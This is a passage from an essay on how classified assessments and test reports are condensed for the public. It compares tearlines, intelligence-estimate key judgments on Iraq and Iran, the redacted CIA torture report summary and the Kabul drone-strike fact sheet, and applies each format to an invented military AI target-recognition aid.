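The third sentence would be true of very different aids. An aid could have made 32 errors in 660 trials and still passed. If six of them had occurred in clear weather, as in the real results, the other 26 would have come from the 60 smoke trials, an error rate of 43 percent. An aid that made a single error in smoke would also have been "less accurate" there, with an error rate of 1.7 percent against 1.0 percent in clear weather. The actual error rate in smoke was 15 percent, but a reader of the tearline could not tell which of these aids the army had bought.

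The writer could even have dropped the third sentence without contradicting the secret report. Arguably, the other two would no longer have given the report's substance, which ODNI requires, but only someone who had read the original would have known.

The agency could improve the text without helping an enemy much. It could add that it ran 660 trials, 60 of them in the difficult conditions, that it tested version 3.1 while units now use version 3.4, and that one of the five testers refused to endorse the conclusion. Directive 209 already has similar rules for threats. Tearlines for public alerts must state how long the information will apply, if the agency knows, and agencies must tell recipients if their view of a source's credibility changes. An army that copied these rules would put an expiry date on its test results and issue a correction after each retraining.

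The additions would answer the questions about trials, versions and dissent, but would not reveal how often the aid labelled civilian vehicles as military in smoke. An official could reasonably release that figure. It would confirm that smoke degrades the aid, but it would help an enemy less than knowing about the weakness to striped tarpaulins, which has to stay in the secret report.

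## Published key judgments and stated confidence

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most formal joint assessment of a question, such as whether another country is building nuclear weapons. It opens with key judgments, a few pages of main conclusions in which analysts say how likely something is and how confident they are. Unlike tearlines, key judgments have a set place for uncertainty and disagreement.

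The US government seldom publishes the key judgments of its intelligence estimates. In 2007 Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, said it had done so for only a handful of hundreds of estimates, according to Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008). Officials changed the wording for the October 2002 public text on Iraq's weapons, and the changes misled readers. They released the key judgments on Iran almost unchanged in December 2007, but many readers were still misled.

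### How the agencies write an estimate

An estimate begins with a request from a senior official, from Congress or from the National Intelligence Council, the office that manages the process. One of the council's specialists sets out the questions, and analysts, often from the CIA, write a draft. The agencies review the draft separately. Their representatives then go through it together line by line, a step called coordination, and assign a confidence level to each key judgment. The agencies that gathered the intelligence must assess the strengths and weaknesses of their own sources. Finally, the agency heads meet as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, and approve the text.

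This normally takes at least several months. The Iran estimate ran to 140 pages and had 1,500 source notes, according to Treverton's case study for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (2013).

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that the law requires an estimate to include the alternative views of individual agencies "whenever the Council considers appropriate". An agency that disagrees can put its view in the text or a footnote if the Council decides the dissent belongs there. The rule does not protect individual analysts who disagree.

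Several organisations with different interests have to examine the same evidence, which is a stronger check than one test agency evaluating a weapon alone. But coordinating their views can also make the result less clear. John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA who ran the estimates, told the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters judgments down.

### Probability words and confidence levels

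ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Directive 203, fixes the words that intelligence analysts may use for probability. A writer chooses one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
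| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing its two sets of likelihood terms, and writers who do so must add a disclaimer. All writers must also explain what makes a major judgment uncertain and tell readers when the judgment differs from an earlier one.

The table works only if readers know it or happen to understand the words as it defines them. In the 1960s, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers answered a survey about what such expressions meant to them. They agreed reasonably well on "likely", "probable" and phrases that express more certainty, but not on "possible" or a wide variety of verb forms. Because the respondents all read or wrote intelligence for a living, the survey is not evidence that the public would agree even on "likely".

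Analysts may not use the scale much either. An analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments complained in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the scale was restrictive and cumbersome, and that only a tiny percentage of those assessments had used it.

Confidence is a separate matter from probability. It describes how good the basis for a judgment is. In a box published with the Iran key judgments, the National Intelligence Council defined three levels:

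- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the question is one analysts can answer solidly.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for the top level.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

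A forecaster with excellent data may have high confidence that the chance of rain is 50 percent. Analysts must now state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. The Iran key judgments, which predate that rule, combine them by assessing "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material usable in a weapon. That wording makes it hard for readers to tell how worried they should be.

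Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not resolved the confusion. In a paper written in 2019 and released under FOIA, the National Intelligence University (2024) pointed out that Directive 203 had never defined the confidence levels. Agencies used different criteria, senior officials who read the assessments were confused, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. The paper also shows that the two scales are not fully independent. It would make no sense for analysts to write that one country would almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then that they had low confidence in this, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

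### The Iraq white paper of 2002

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, senators asked the intelligence agencies for an estimate of Iraq's programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The agencies delivered it on October 1, about three weeks later. A few days after that, the government published a white paper that served as the estimate's public version. Officials had begun the paper in May, at the request of the National Security Council. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, identified a draft from July, two months before the senators' request. Staff later added declassified key judgments from the estimate to the paper.

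The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in 2004. The Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* showed much of the wording side by side.

| Subject | Secret estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
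| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the same four |
| Biological attack | Iraq could deliver agents by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, with a dissent from Air Force intelligence | Probably for biological weapons, with no mention of the Air Force |

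The committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public by removing the caveats. Officials explained that they had cut phrases such as "we assess" for reasons of style. They thought the paper might be published in the name of the whole government, and readers would not know who "we" were. That may well have been the reason, but a judgment without "we assess" reads as a fact. The committee also asked George Tenet, who headed the CIA, and Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, about the addition concerning the homeland. Neither could explain it or say who had made it.

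The white paper also played down dissent. The secret estimate recorded that the Department of Energy, which had the government's leading nuclear experts, thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. The white paper mentioned disagreement but named no agency, and it attributed the more alarming view to "most intelligence specialists", although the four agencies that analysed every kind of intelligence were split two to two.

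Officials gave the committee a security reason for leaving out the names. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for ordinary rockets, it would know that rockets were a plausible cover story. This is a real reason for secrecy, and a similar one would apply to a dissent about an AI system's weaknesses, but it does not justify using "most" to describe an even split.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that all the changes made the picture look more dangerous. This was true except in one place, where the white paper added "probably" before the list of chemical agents, making the claim slightly more cautious.

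Restoring every caveat would not have made the white paper accurate. Iraq did not have the weapons, and the committee found that most of the major key judgments in the secret estimate overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it. Some caveats were also missing from the secret key judgments themselves. A CIA analyst told the committee that they stated without qualification that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, while the body of the same document was worded more carefully. A public text can therefore match the key judgments word for word and still lack qualifications that a cleared reader would find later in the classified document.

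### The Iran key judgments of 2007

After their white paper on Iraq, US intelligence agencies resolved to publish key judgments from the estimates themselves instead of writing another. They included disagreements in those judgments. In the Iran estimate, for example, the State Department's intelligence bureau said Iran was unlikely to be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon before 2013, while other agencies thought it could do so as early as 2010.

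Congress had required the estimate in a defence act and said that the director should submit an unclassified summary of the key judgments if this was consistent with protecting sources and methods. The National Intelligence Board nevertheless decided on November 27, 2007 not to publish anything. President George W. Bush overruled it within days, and the key judgments were published on December 3.

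The key judgments of the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran opened by stating, with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". The same sentence added, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing weapons. A footnote defined a nuclear weapons programme as work on designing and building the weapon itself, together with secret uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared and described as civil, which was continuing and which American diplomats were trying to stop with sanctions.

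Hardly anyone noticed the footnote. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a great victory, and Bush later wrote that other countries lost interest in new sanctions. Critics of the administration took the estimate as proof that the White House had exaggerated another threat. Dennis Ross, a veteran Middle East diplomat, objected that building a warhead is not very difficult or expensive compared with producing the material for its core. On that view, Iran had stopped the easier part of the work and was still doing the harder part, and readers needed to know this to understand the first sentence. According to Treverton, the key judgments never spelled it out.

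The analysts listed the halt in Iran's nuclear weapons program first because it was new. They had recently told Congress and the president that Iran was determined to get nuclear weapons, and the first version of Directive 203 required them to point out when an assessment had changed. The order also made sense for the officials they were writing for, who knew that enrichment determined how soon Iran could build a weapon, but it was misleading for almost everyone else.

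When the White House decided to publish, it was too late to fix the wording because members of Congress already had the secret version and would have compared the two. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, called this "a Greek tragedy" because any helpful rewording would have looked like manipulation. McConnell described the same problem in Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009). He said that with advance notice he would have opened with the three parts of a weapons programme (fissile material, a warhead and a means of delivery) and made clear that Iran had halted only work on the warhead. This correction is still narrower than the footnote, which also covered secret enrichment.

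Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, defended both the estimate and its release. He thought the United States had some duty to tell other governments that its assessment had changed, because it had used the earlier one to persuade them to act against Iran. He blamed the reaction on "spin and fantasy". Despite the criticism, intelligence chiefs repeated the estimate's main finding until at least early 2012, and new information tended to confirm it.

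Treverton accepts that the analysis was careful but faults the presentation. He would have begun the key judgments with a prominent warning that they did not cover Iran's declared programme. He also thinks the drafters should have foreseen the effect of their first sentence, since Congress would read it even if the public did not. His criticism is more useful than Fingar's defence to anyone writing about tests, because it concerns presentation, which a writer can control. Every statement in the Iran text was accurate by its own definitions, but the most important definition was at the bottom of the page.

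### Would publication make analysts less candid?

Six weeks before the Iran release, McConnell had issued a policy against declassifying key judgments. *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (Aftergood, 2007) quotes his October 24 memo. Analysts were to draft without presuming release, and only the director could decide to declassify, after the board had approved the whole estimate. McConnell's main reason was to protect candour, because he saw "a real and a perceived danger" that analysts who expected publication would "adopt less bold approaches" or change how they described events. His deputy David Shedd gave reporters the same explanation (Dawn, *US intelligence discontinues publication of reports*).

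Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed with McConnell. He thought it was hard to write a summary for release without wondering how each sentence would read in the New York Times, and that this added to the political pressure on analysts. Michael Tanji, a veteran intelligence employee who had contributed to several estimates, replied that public opinion was not a factor.

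Both were arguing from experience. Testing the claim would require comparing estimates that analysts wrote for publication with similar ones they expected to stay secret, and the few releases offer little material for that. The agencies do write some judgments for the public every year. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the law requires, covers subjects from terrorism to AI. It shows that analysts can write for the public, but outsiders cannot compare it with what the same people write in secret.

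Another reply is that secrecy is hard to guarantee. Vice President Dick Cheney supported the Iran release partly because he expected a leak. Treverton therefore advises authors to assume that key judgments will become public and to include enough context for outsiders, without softening the findings. By 2009 McConnell mostly agreed. He still opposed publication, but wanted key judgments that would not mislead if they became public. Under his 2007 policy, analysts were to consider release only after they had finished writing, which worked against this aim. When the government revised the Iran estimate in 2011, it followed the spirit of that policy and published neither the estimate nor its key judgments.

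The candour objection is weaker for weapons tests than for intelligence estimates where it concerns findings, but stronger where it concerns dissent. An author who fears a headline can easily change "probably" to "possibly" in an estimate, but would find it harder to change nine errors to six in a test report, especially if other people hold the data. Dissent in an estimate is attributed to a whole agency, so individual analysts stay anonymous. If a published summary noted that one of five testers refused to endorse a result, that tester's superiors, and perhaps reporters, would have only five names to consider.

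### What happened after the Tren de Aragua memo

A recent case illustrates the fear of reprisal. In 2025 the Trump administration used the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. It justified this partly by claiming that Venezuela's government, then led by Nicolás Maduro, directed the gang. The National Intelligence Council examined the claim in a memo dated April 7, which was shorter and less formal than an estimate. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, obtained a redacted copy through FOIA on May 5.

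The public radio station WRVO (2025) quoted the council's main judgment, which was that the Maduro government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang "and is not directing" its operations in the United States. Under Directive 203, "probably" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent. It is unclear whether the word also covers the second half of the sentence, which would otherwise be a flat statement of fact. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025) was less careful, stating that the agencies "do not believe" the president's claim, which is a fair headline but leaves out the "probably".

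Unlike the Iraq white paper, the released memo named an agency that disagreed, the FBI, which dissented in part (Common Dreams, 2025). Lawyers for people challenging removal under the act were also able to use the memo, asking a federal appeals court in June to consider it as evidence (ACLU, *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record*, 2025).

Political officials had tried to change the assessment before the public saw it. According to the timeline in CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Joe Kent, an aide to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked for a new version that reflected "basic common sense". On April 3 he reportedly wrote that the text needed rewriting so nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. It is unclear which draft he meant. The final memo still contradicted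 the president's claim.

Later in May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence. Other analysts could easily conclude that the two were dismissed because of the memo, though the timing alone does not prove it. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence officers have learned from a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances that only silence keeps their jobs safe.

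This gives some support to McConnell's worry that analysts would censor themselves because the public might read their work. But in 2025 the analysts kept their judgment, and the reported pressure came from a superior who was worried about how others might use the document. Keeping such a memo secret would protect its authors from newspapers but not from the officials who can dismiss them. For authors to stay candid when their work is published, they probably need job protection more than secrecy.

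### Key judgments on the invented aid

Directive 203 does not apply to an army's test agency, but the agency could borrow the format for the target-recognition aid. With the Iran release in mind, its authors might put the scope first and the bad news before the good:

> These judgments concern version 3.1 of an aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. They rest on trials by the army's operational test agency, which is independent of the developer, in clear weather and in smoke with the video link jammed. In smoke with jamming, the aid is very likely to label a vehicle correctly, but it makes errors far more often than in clear weather, and it sometimes labels civilian vehicles as military. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because we ran few trials, all on the same two afternoons. In clear weather, the aid is almost certain to label a vehicle correctly.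 We have high confidence in this judgment because we ran many trials. Across all trials, most of them in clear weather, the aid met its accuracy requirement. One of the five testers does not endorse these judgments and believes that the army should not use the aid in smoke, and that the smoke trials were too few to show how badly it might perform.

| Question | What the key judgments contain | Answered? |
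|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | The task and both sets of conditions | Yes |
| Trials in each condition | "Many" and "few" | Partly |
| Number of failures | A probability band for each condition | Partly |
| Uncertainty | Confidence levels with reasons, but no interval | Partly |
| Kinds of failure and their harm | Civilian vehicles labelled as military, but not how often, and nothing on tarpaulins | Partly |
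| Version tested and version in use | The version tested | Partly |
| Who ran the test | An agency independent of the developer | Yes |
| Dissent | The dissenting view and its reasons | Yes |

This is a clear improvement on the tearline, which fully covered only who ran the test. The format prompts authors to explain their uncertainty. The authors included the dissent voluntarily, since the legal rule for estimates covers disagreement between agencies but not within one.

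The probability words are the weak point of the key judgments. "Very likely" covers anything from 80 to 95 percent, so it would fit both an aid that made 3 errors in 60 smoke trials and one that made 12. The measured error rate of 15 percent corresponds to 85 percent accuracy, which falls inside that band, but the interval for the error rate runs up to 26.6 percent, and the corresponding accuracy of 73.4 percent belongs to "likely". Directive 203 has no rule for choosing a word when the interval crosses two bands. The confidence level does not help much, because another author could defend "low" confidence on the same evidence.

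"Confidence" means different things in testing and in intelligence estimates. When a statistician claims 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, the 95 percent comes from a calculation that anyone with the data can repeat. In an intelligence estimate, "high confidence" is an opinion about the quality of the evidence. A reader who knows the statistical meaning may think that testers who report "high confidence" have calculated something when they have only formed an opinion.

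An official could also release this text selectively, as happened with the Iraq estimate. Moving judgment C to the top and deleting the confidence sentences, the civilian errors and the dissent would leave a short, reassuring summary that contradicted nothing in the secret report. The official could even add that the aid is "very unlikely" to label a civilian vehicle as military in smoke. It mislabeled 5 of 30, or 17 percent, which is well within the probability table's band for "very unlikely".

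Intelligence analysts need such words because they often judge events that happen only once, such as Iran's decision, and so have no repeated outcomes to count. The test agency had repeated trials and counted the errors. "Nine errors in 60 trials" is shorter than judgment A, can be understood without a table, and lets a reader calculate the uncertainty. It would give an enemy a more exact figure, but judgment A already reveals that smoke makes the aid worse. If the releasing authority is willing to publish that, it has little reason to replace the count with an adjective.

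## Redacted summaries of the CIA torture report and the Kabul strike inquiry

A redacted report could tell an outsider more than a tearline or a set of key judgments because it keeps the evaluators' own words, including their counts and dissents. But much depends on which words the reviewer removes and whether anyone who has read the original can object. When reviewers redacted the Senate's study of CIA torture in 2014, senators who knew the full text fought over the deletions for four months. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon published one page and withheld the report itself.

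### A study that the CIA had to clear

In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its interrogations of two prisoners held in secret after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables described the sessions well enough, and offered to let committee staff read them. The staff found treatment far more brutal than Hayden had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's whole detention and interrogation programme.

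In *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, a speech given on the day of publication, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said investigators went through more than 6.3 million pages of CIA records (Feinstein, 2014). Their study of the detention of at least 119 people runs to 6,700 pages with 38,000 footnotes. They also wrote a summary of about 500 pages, which the committee chose to publish.

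*Musgrave v. Warner*, a federal appeals court opinion (Pillard, 2024), recounts that the committee and the CIA agreed in 2009 on conditions for access to the records. Any report would carry the highest classification of any document it drew on. Before publishing a version, the committee would submit the text to the CIA for classification review and, if necessary, redaction, so the agency under investigation would help decide how much of the investigation the public could read.

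The committee approved the study 9 to 6 in December 2012 and asked the administration for comments. The CIA replied six months later. The committee corrected one bullet point and recorded its other disagreements with the agency in the text, partly in footnotes. In April 2014 it voted, 12 to 3 by Feinstein's count, to declassify the summary, the findings, and the separate views of its members, including those of the Republican minority. It postponed declassifying the full study because reviewing all 6,700 pages would have delayed publication.

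### What fifteen percent can hide

The administration returned the summary on August 1, 2014. The same day, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that reviewers had declassified more than 85 percent of it and that half of the redactions were in footnotes (Clapper, 2014, *DNI Clapper Statement on the Minimal Redactions to Senate RDI Report*). He was confident that the public would get "a full view" of the committee's work. Four days later, Feinstein replied in a statement that the redactions "eliminate or obscure key facts" behind the findings (published by Bennett, 2014, in *Senator Feinstein*).

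One dispute was over pseudonyms. The committee had replaced the names of CIA officers with invented ones, and the reviewers blacked out many of those too, as The Nation's *Senators to Obama* reported. A pseudonym hides who an officer is but still lets a reader follow that officer through the story. Suppose one passage describes an officer approving a harsh technique, and another, two hundred pages later, describes an officer assuring a superior that nobody had used it. A reader could tell from the pseudonyms whether they were the same person, but not if both names were blacked out.

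The blog emptywheel (2014) concluded that the CIA wanted to hide evidence of crimes, because pseudonyms would have let readers list what each officer did. Deleting the pseudonyms would have hidden such evidence, but that does not prove the CIA's motive. Such a list could also help a foreign intelligence service identify an officer by matching postings and dates, which is an example of the mosaic effect. A reviewer worried about this could have removed a few dates or places and kept the pseudonyms.

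The reviewers also removed evidence on the most contested question, whether torture had worked. Reason (2014) quoted a Washington Post report that the reviewers had cut material showing that some information credited to prisoners really came from other sources, such as intercepted communications. The committee's argument depended on this material. The CIA had claimed that its techniques produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence. The committee's staff checked 20 examples that the agency had presented as successes and rejected all of them, finding in each case that the agencies had information from elsewhere that led to the arrest or stopped the plot, that the prisoner's information had played no part, or that the plot was not a real threat.

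In a case of the first kind, the whole proof may be half a sentence naming the other source, perhaps ten words in a case study of several pages. If a reviewer blacks it out, readers still see the CIA's claim and the committee's denial but can't tell which is right.

Similarly, Clapper's figure for the footnotes is less reassuring than it seems. Feinstein described the documents cited in the footnotes as the factual basis for the study's conclusions, so a redaction in a footnote can leave a finding intact but remove the only way to check it.

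The percentage counts every deleted word equally, so it understated the damage but could as easily have overstated it. Senator Martin Heinrich, a member of the committee, said that nobody could properly read a novel with 15 percent of its words blacked out. But if all the deleted words had been the names of foreign towns, a reader would have lost little. The percentage also depends on the denominator. Emptywheel pointed out that the text cleared in August was about 6.2 percent of the full study, and both her figure and Clapper's 85 percent were correct.

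### What the committee could bargain with

Feinstein refused to publish until the administration had dealt with the redactions "to the committee's satisfaction", as Privacy SOS quoted her. Negotiations went on until December. On December 8 the White House counsel, W. Neil Eggleston, wrote to her that they had worked through more than 400 of the committee's requests, and that over 93 percent of the text was now declassified. Udall (2014), a Democratic member of the committee, said in his speech *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* that "just a few" disagreements remained.

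The committee did well partly because its members and staff knew what the redactions covered. They could explain which finding a deletion undermined and suggest a narrower deletion, whereas an ordinary reader can complain only that a passage is missing.

The committee also decided when to publish, which gave it leverage over President Barack Obama because he had publicly supported release. A threat to withhold the report would not have put pressure on the CIA, which, as Feinstein told the Senate, did not want it released. Senators could also disclose findings themselves. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from legal action over what they say in the chamber, and on December 10 Udall used a speech there to disclose findings from a secret internal CIA review. The administration could not rule out that a senator would do the same with the study.

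Feinstein accepted a summary with 7 percent of the text still redacted, and told the Senate that the CIA's redactions limited what she could say about interrogators with histories of violence and abuse. If she had held out for the last few passages, the summary might never have appeared, because in January 2015 a Republican, Richard Burr, replaced her as chairman and asked the agencies to return their copies of the full study.

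### Was the study one-sided?

The summary of the CIA torture report came out on December 9, 2014. The public could also read the Republican minority's views and the CIA's June 2013 response, and so compare the accusations with the defence, which a tearline or a set of key judgments does not allow.

The critics had good reason to complain. The Republicans had withdrawn from the work in 2009, so only the majority's staff wrote the study, and they interviewed nobody. Without interviews, an investigator may misread a cable that the officer who wrote it could have explained. In its response, the CIA conceded that it had managed the programme badly at first, but said that it had corrected the failures by early 2003. It still insisted that the interrogations had produced unique intelligence that saved lives.

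Feinstein answered that interviews had been impossible. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation of CIA officers and would not coordinate with the committee, and the CIA would not instruct its employees to take part while they might face charges. Kit Bond, the senior Republican, cited the same investigation as his reason for withdrawing. The staff instead used records of interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral history programme had conducted while the interrogations were going on, including some with George Tenet, the former director. Feinstein also corrected the common misreading that the committee had found prisoners never gave useful information. It had concluded only that the coercive techniques had not produced useful information that was unavailable elsewhere.

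Better support for the study comes from inside the CIA. Leon Panetta, who became director in 2009, set up a group to review the same documents that the committee was receiving. According to Udall, this group also found that the agency had repeatedly given Congress, the president and the public inaccurate information about how well the techniques worked. The group's members had no obvious reason to favour the Democrats. But Udall supported the study, and in 2014 the public had to take his word for what the group had written.

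The lack of interviews may have mattered most at a prison in Afghanistan that the committee called COBALT, where the CIA kept few formal records. The agency told the committee that it had waterboarded only three men, none of them there. (In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a bound prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning.) In November 2026, newly declassified records cast doubt on that number. Democracy Now!'s *Ex-Contractor's Testimony Suggests CIA Tortured More Prisoners Than It Admitted* (2026) reported that a former CIA translator told an FBI agent in 2012 that he had seen a man he called Bahir lying on a board whose head was tilted down into water. The details match COBALT, but this is one man's account, and nobody has established which prisoner he meant.

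If the translator was right, an interview revealed something that 6.3 million pages of records had not. That supports the critics' objection to the study's method, but it suggests that the study understated the abuse, whereas the critics argued that it overstated it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New records reveal extent of CIA detainee waterboarding after September 11*, the committee wrote in the 2014 summary that the full details of the interrogations at COBALT were largely unknown. It also described a photograph of a waterboard there, surrounded by buckets, which the CIA could not explain. Those passages were not redacted, so readers could see twelve years in advance where the count of three was weakest.

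### Where the full study is now

As far as the public record showed in late 2026, nobody had published the full 6,700-page report. Most agencies returned their copies when Burr asked for them, but Obama kept one in his presidential records. A federal judge ordered the Defense Department to keep another and had a further copy stored securely with the district court, for cases brought by prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

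Courts have ruled out the two obvious ways to obtain the full study. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the study belongs to Congress, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as Courthouse News reported. Shawn Musgrave, a journalist, then sued the committee itself to make it finish the declassification review that Feinstein had postponed. The appeals court ruled against him in June 2024. Judge Pillard reasoned that a committee report is a legislative document, and that the Speech or Debate Clause, which had let Udall reveal secrets in the Senate, bars courts from forcing Congress to disclose one.

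### One page on the Kabul strike

On August 29, 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, they followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a drone missile. They believed the driver was about to bomb the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the containers he had loaded into the car held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

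There were at least two military inquiries. Central Command, which ran the war, carried out its own, and on September 17 its commander, General Frank McKenzie, called the strike a mistake. The inspector general of the Air Force, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then conducted a separate investigation and presented it to reporters on November 3. His report is secret. The public received the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a fact sheet of one page. (CIVCAS is military shorthand for civilian casualties.)

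In the fact sheet, the Pentagon confirmed that the car and its driver had posed no risk, and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". The fact sheet also stated that investigators had interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, and had found no violation of law. It recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation and a review of how units check for civilians.

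Some of the most important facts are missing from the page or hard to recognise in it. One finding was that the assessment of "individuals in the target area was inaccurate". Reporters at the briefing learned that the drone's video had shown a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* notes that General Said revealed this only when prompted. He explained that nobody had noticed the child at the time, and that an observer would have had to look very hard. That may be a fair excuse, but someone who read only the page would not have known about the child.

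The legal conclusion is equally hard to check. General Said told reporters that the strike was an honest mistake, not negligence, but the Pentagon published none of the legal analysis. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and had access to more information, said he had "serious concerns that are unaddressed" in the public account (CBS News, *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*), but he could not say what they were.

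### The pages released in 2023

In January 2023, after the New York Times sued under the Freedom of Information Act, Central Command released 66 partly redacted pages from its own inquiry into the Kabul strike. General Said's inquiry was separate and did not rely on earlier reviews, so readers cannot use these pages to check whether his one-page summary was faithful to his report. They can, however, compare the summary with what witnesses said about the strike.

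The witnesses' statements support the fact sheet's finding on the cause, confirmation bias. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the victims' families, said the statements showed that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see".

The Kabul summary is weaker on what officials knew after the strike. In it, the Pentagon said that early reviews had been hurried and that its inaccurate public statements rested on information officials "genuinely believed" was good enough. But the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reported that six of nine witnesses said they had learned almost immediately that the strike might have killed civilians, one of them within about 20 minutes. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead.

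On the day of the strike, a spokesman said that Central Command had "no indications at this time" of civilian casualties. It is unclear whether he spoke before or after the analysts reached their view. On September 1, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, acknowledged that other people might have died but still called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on September 17, nineteen days after the strike.

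The fact sheet's explanation covers two beliefs, that Ahmadi was a terrorist and that no civilians had been hurt. Officials may well have continued to believe the first for some time. It is much harder to accept that they sincerely believed the second, since their own analysts thought otherwise by the same evening. A timeline of a few lines would have separated the two beliefs, and it is difficult to see what an enemy would have learned from it.

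General Said's reason for keeping the report secret was to protect sources and methods. This is a good reason to withhold details of how the drone's operators gathered and interpreted intelligence, but it does not easily justify withholding the rest, and the Pentagon has disclosed more in comparable cases. In 2016, while the war was still going on, it released a redacted 120-page report on an American airstrike that hit a hospital in Kunduz, along with hundreds of pages of supporting documents. (The Just Security writer, who drew this comparison, had advised the charity that ran the hospital.) According to the Army's public summary of its review of a 2019 strike in Syria, the reviewers examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video.

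Official views of what must stay secret can also change quickly. The day after General Said's briefing, the Pentagon's press secretary said he knew of no plans to release more video of the Kabul strike. Eleven weeks later, after a lawsuit by the same newspaper, the Pentagon declassified and published the footage, as News4JAX's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022) reported.

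For many inquiries, the public gets even less. In August 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general listed another classified evaluation of the Kabul strike on a web page that gives its title, number and date. The page for the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Air Force’s Implementation of Logistics Requirements* (2026) also includes the words "no redacted version is available".

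### The invented evaluation with black bars

A redacted report can show that a finding exists while hiding its content. In an evaluation that dealt partly with civilian casualties, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2021) disclosed that Central Command "agreed with the recommendation to" take some action, but blacked out the action. The label on the redaction cites section 1.7(e) of Obama's order on classification, which lets officials classify a compilation of harmless facts.

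Suppose that the secret report on the target-recognition aid opens with a summary of 121 words, and that a reviewer blacks out whatever describes a weakness:

> The army's operational test agency, which is independent of the developer, tested version 3.1 of an aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. In 600 trials in clear weather, the aid made 6 errors. In 60 trials in ████████████████, it made █ errors, ████████████████████. ██████████████████████████████. Overall, it mislabelled 2.3 percent of vehicles and met the requirement of fewer than 5 percent. Units now use version 3.4, which the agency has not tested. One of the five testers does not endorse the conclusion and believes that ██████████████████.

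The reviewer made a mistake, because readers can still work out that the aid failed in 15 percent of the trials whose conditions are secret. An error rate of 2.3 percent over 660 trials means 15 errors, since 14 would round to 2.1 percent and 16 to 2.4. Six of the 15 occurred in clear weather, so the other nine must have occurred under the redacted conditions.

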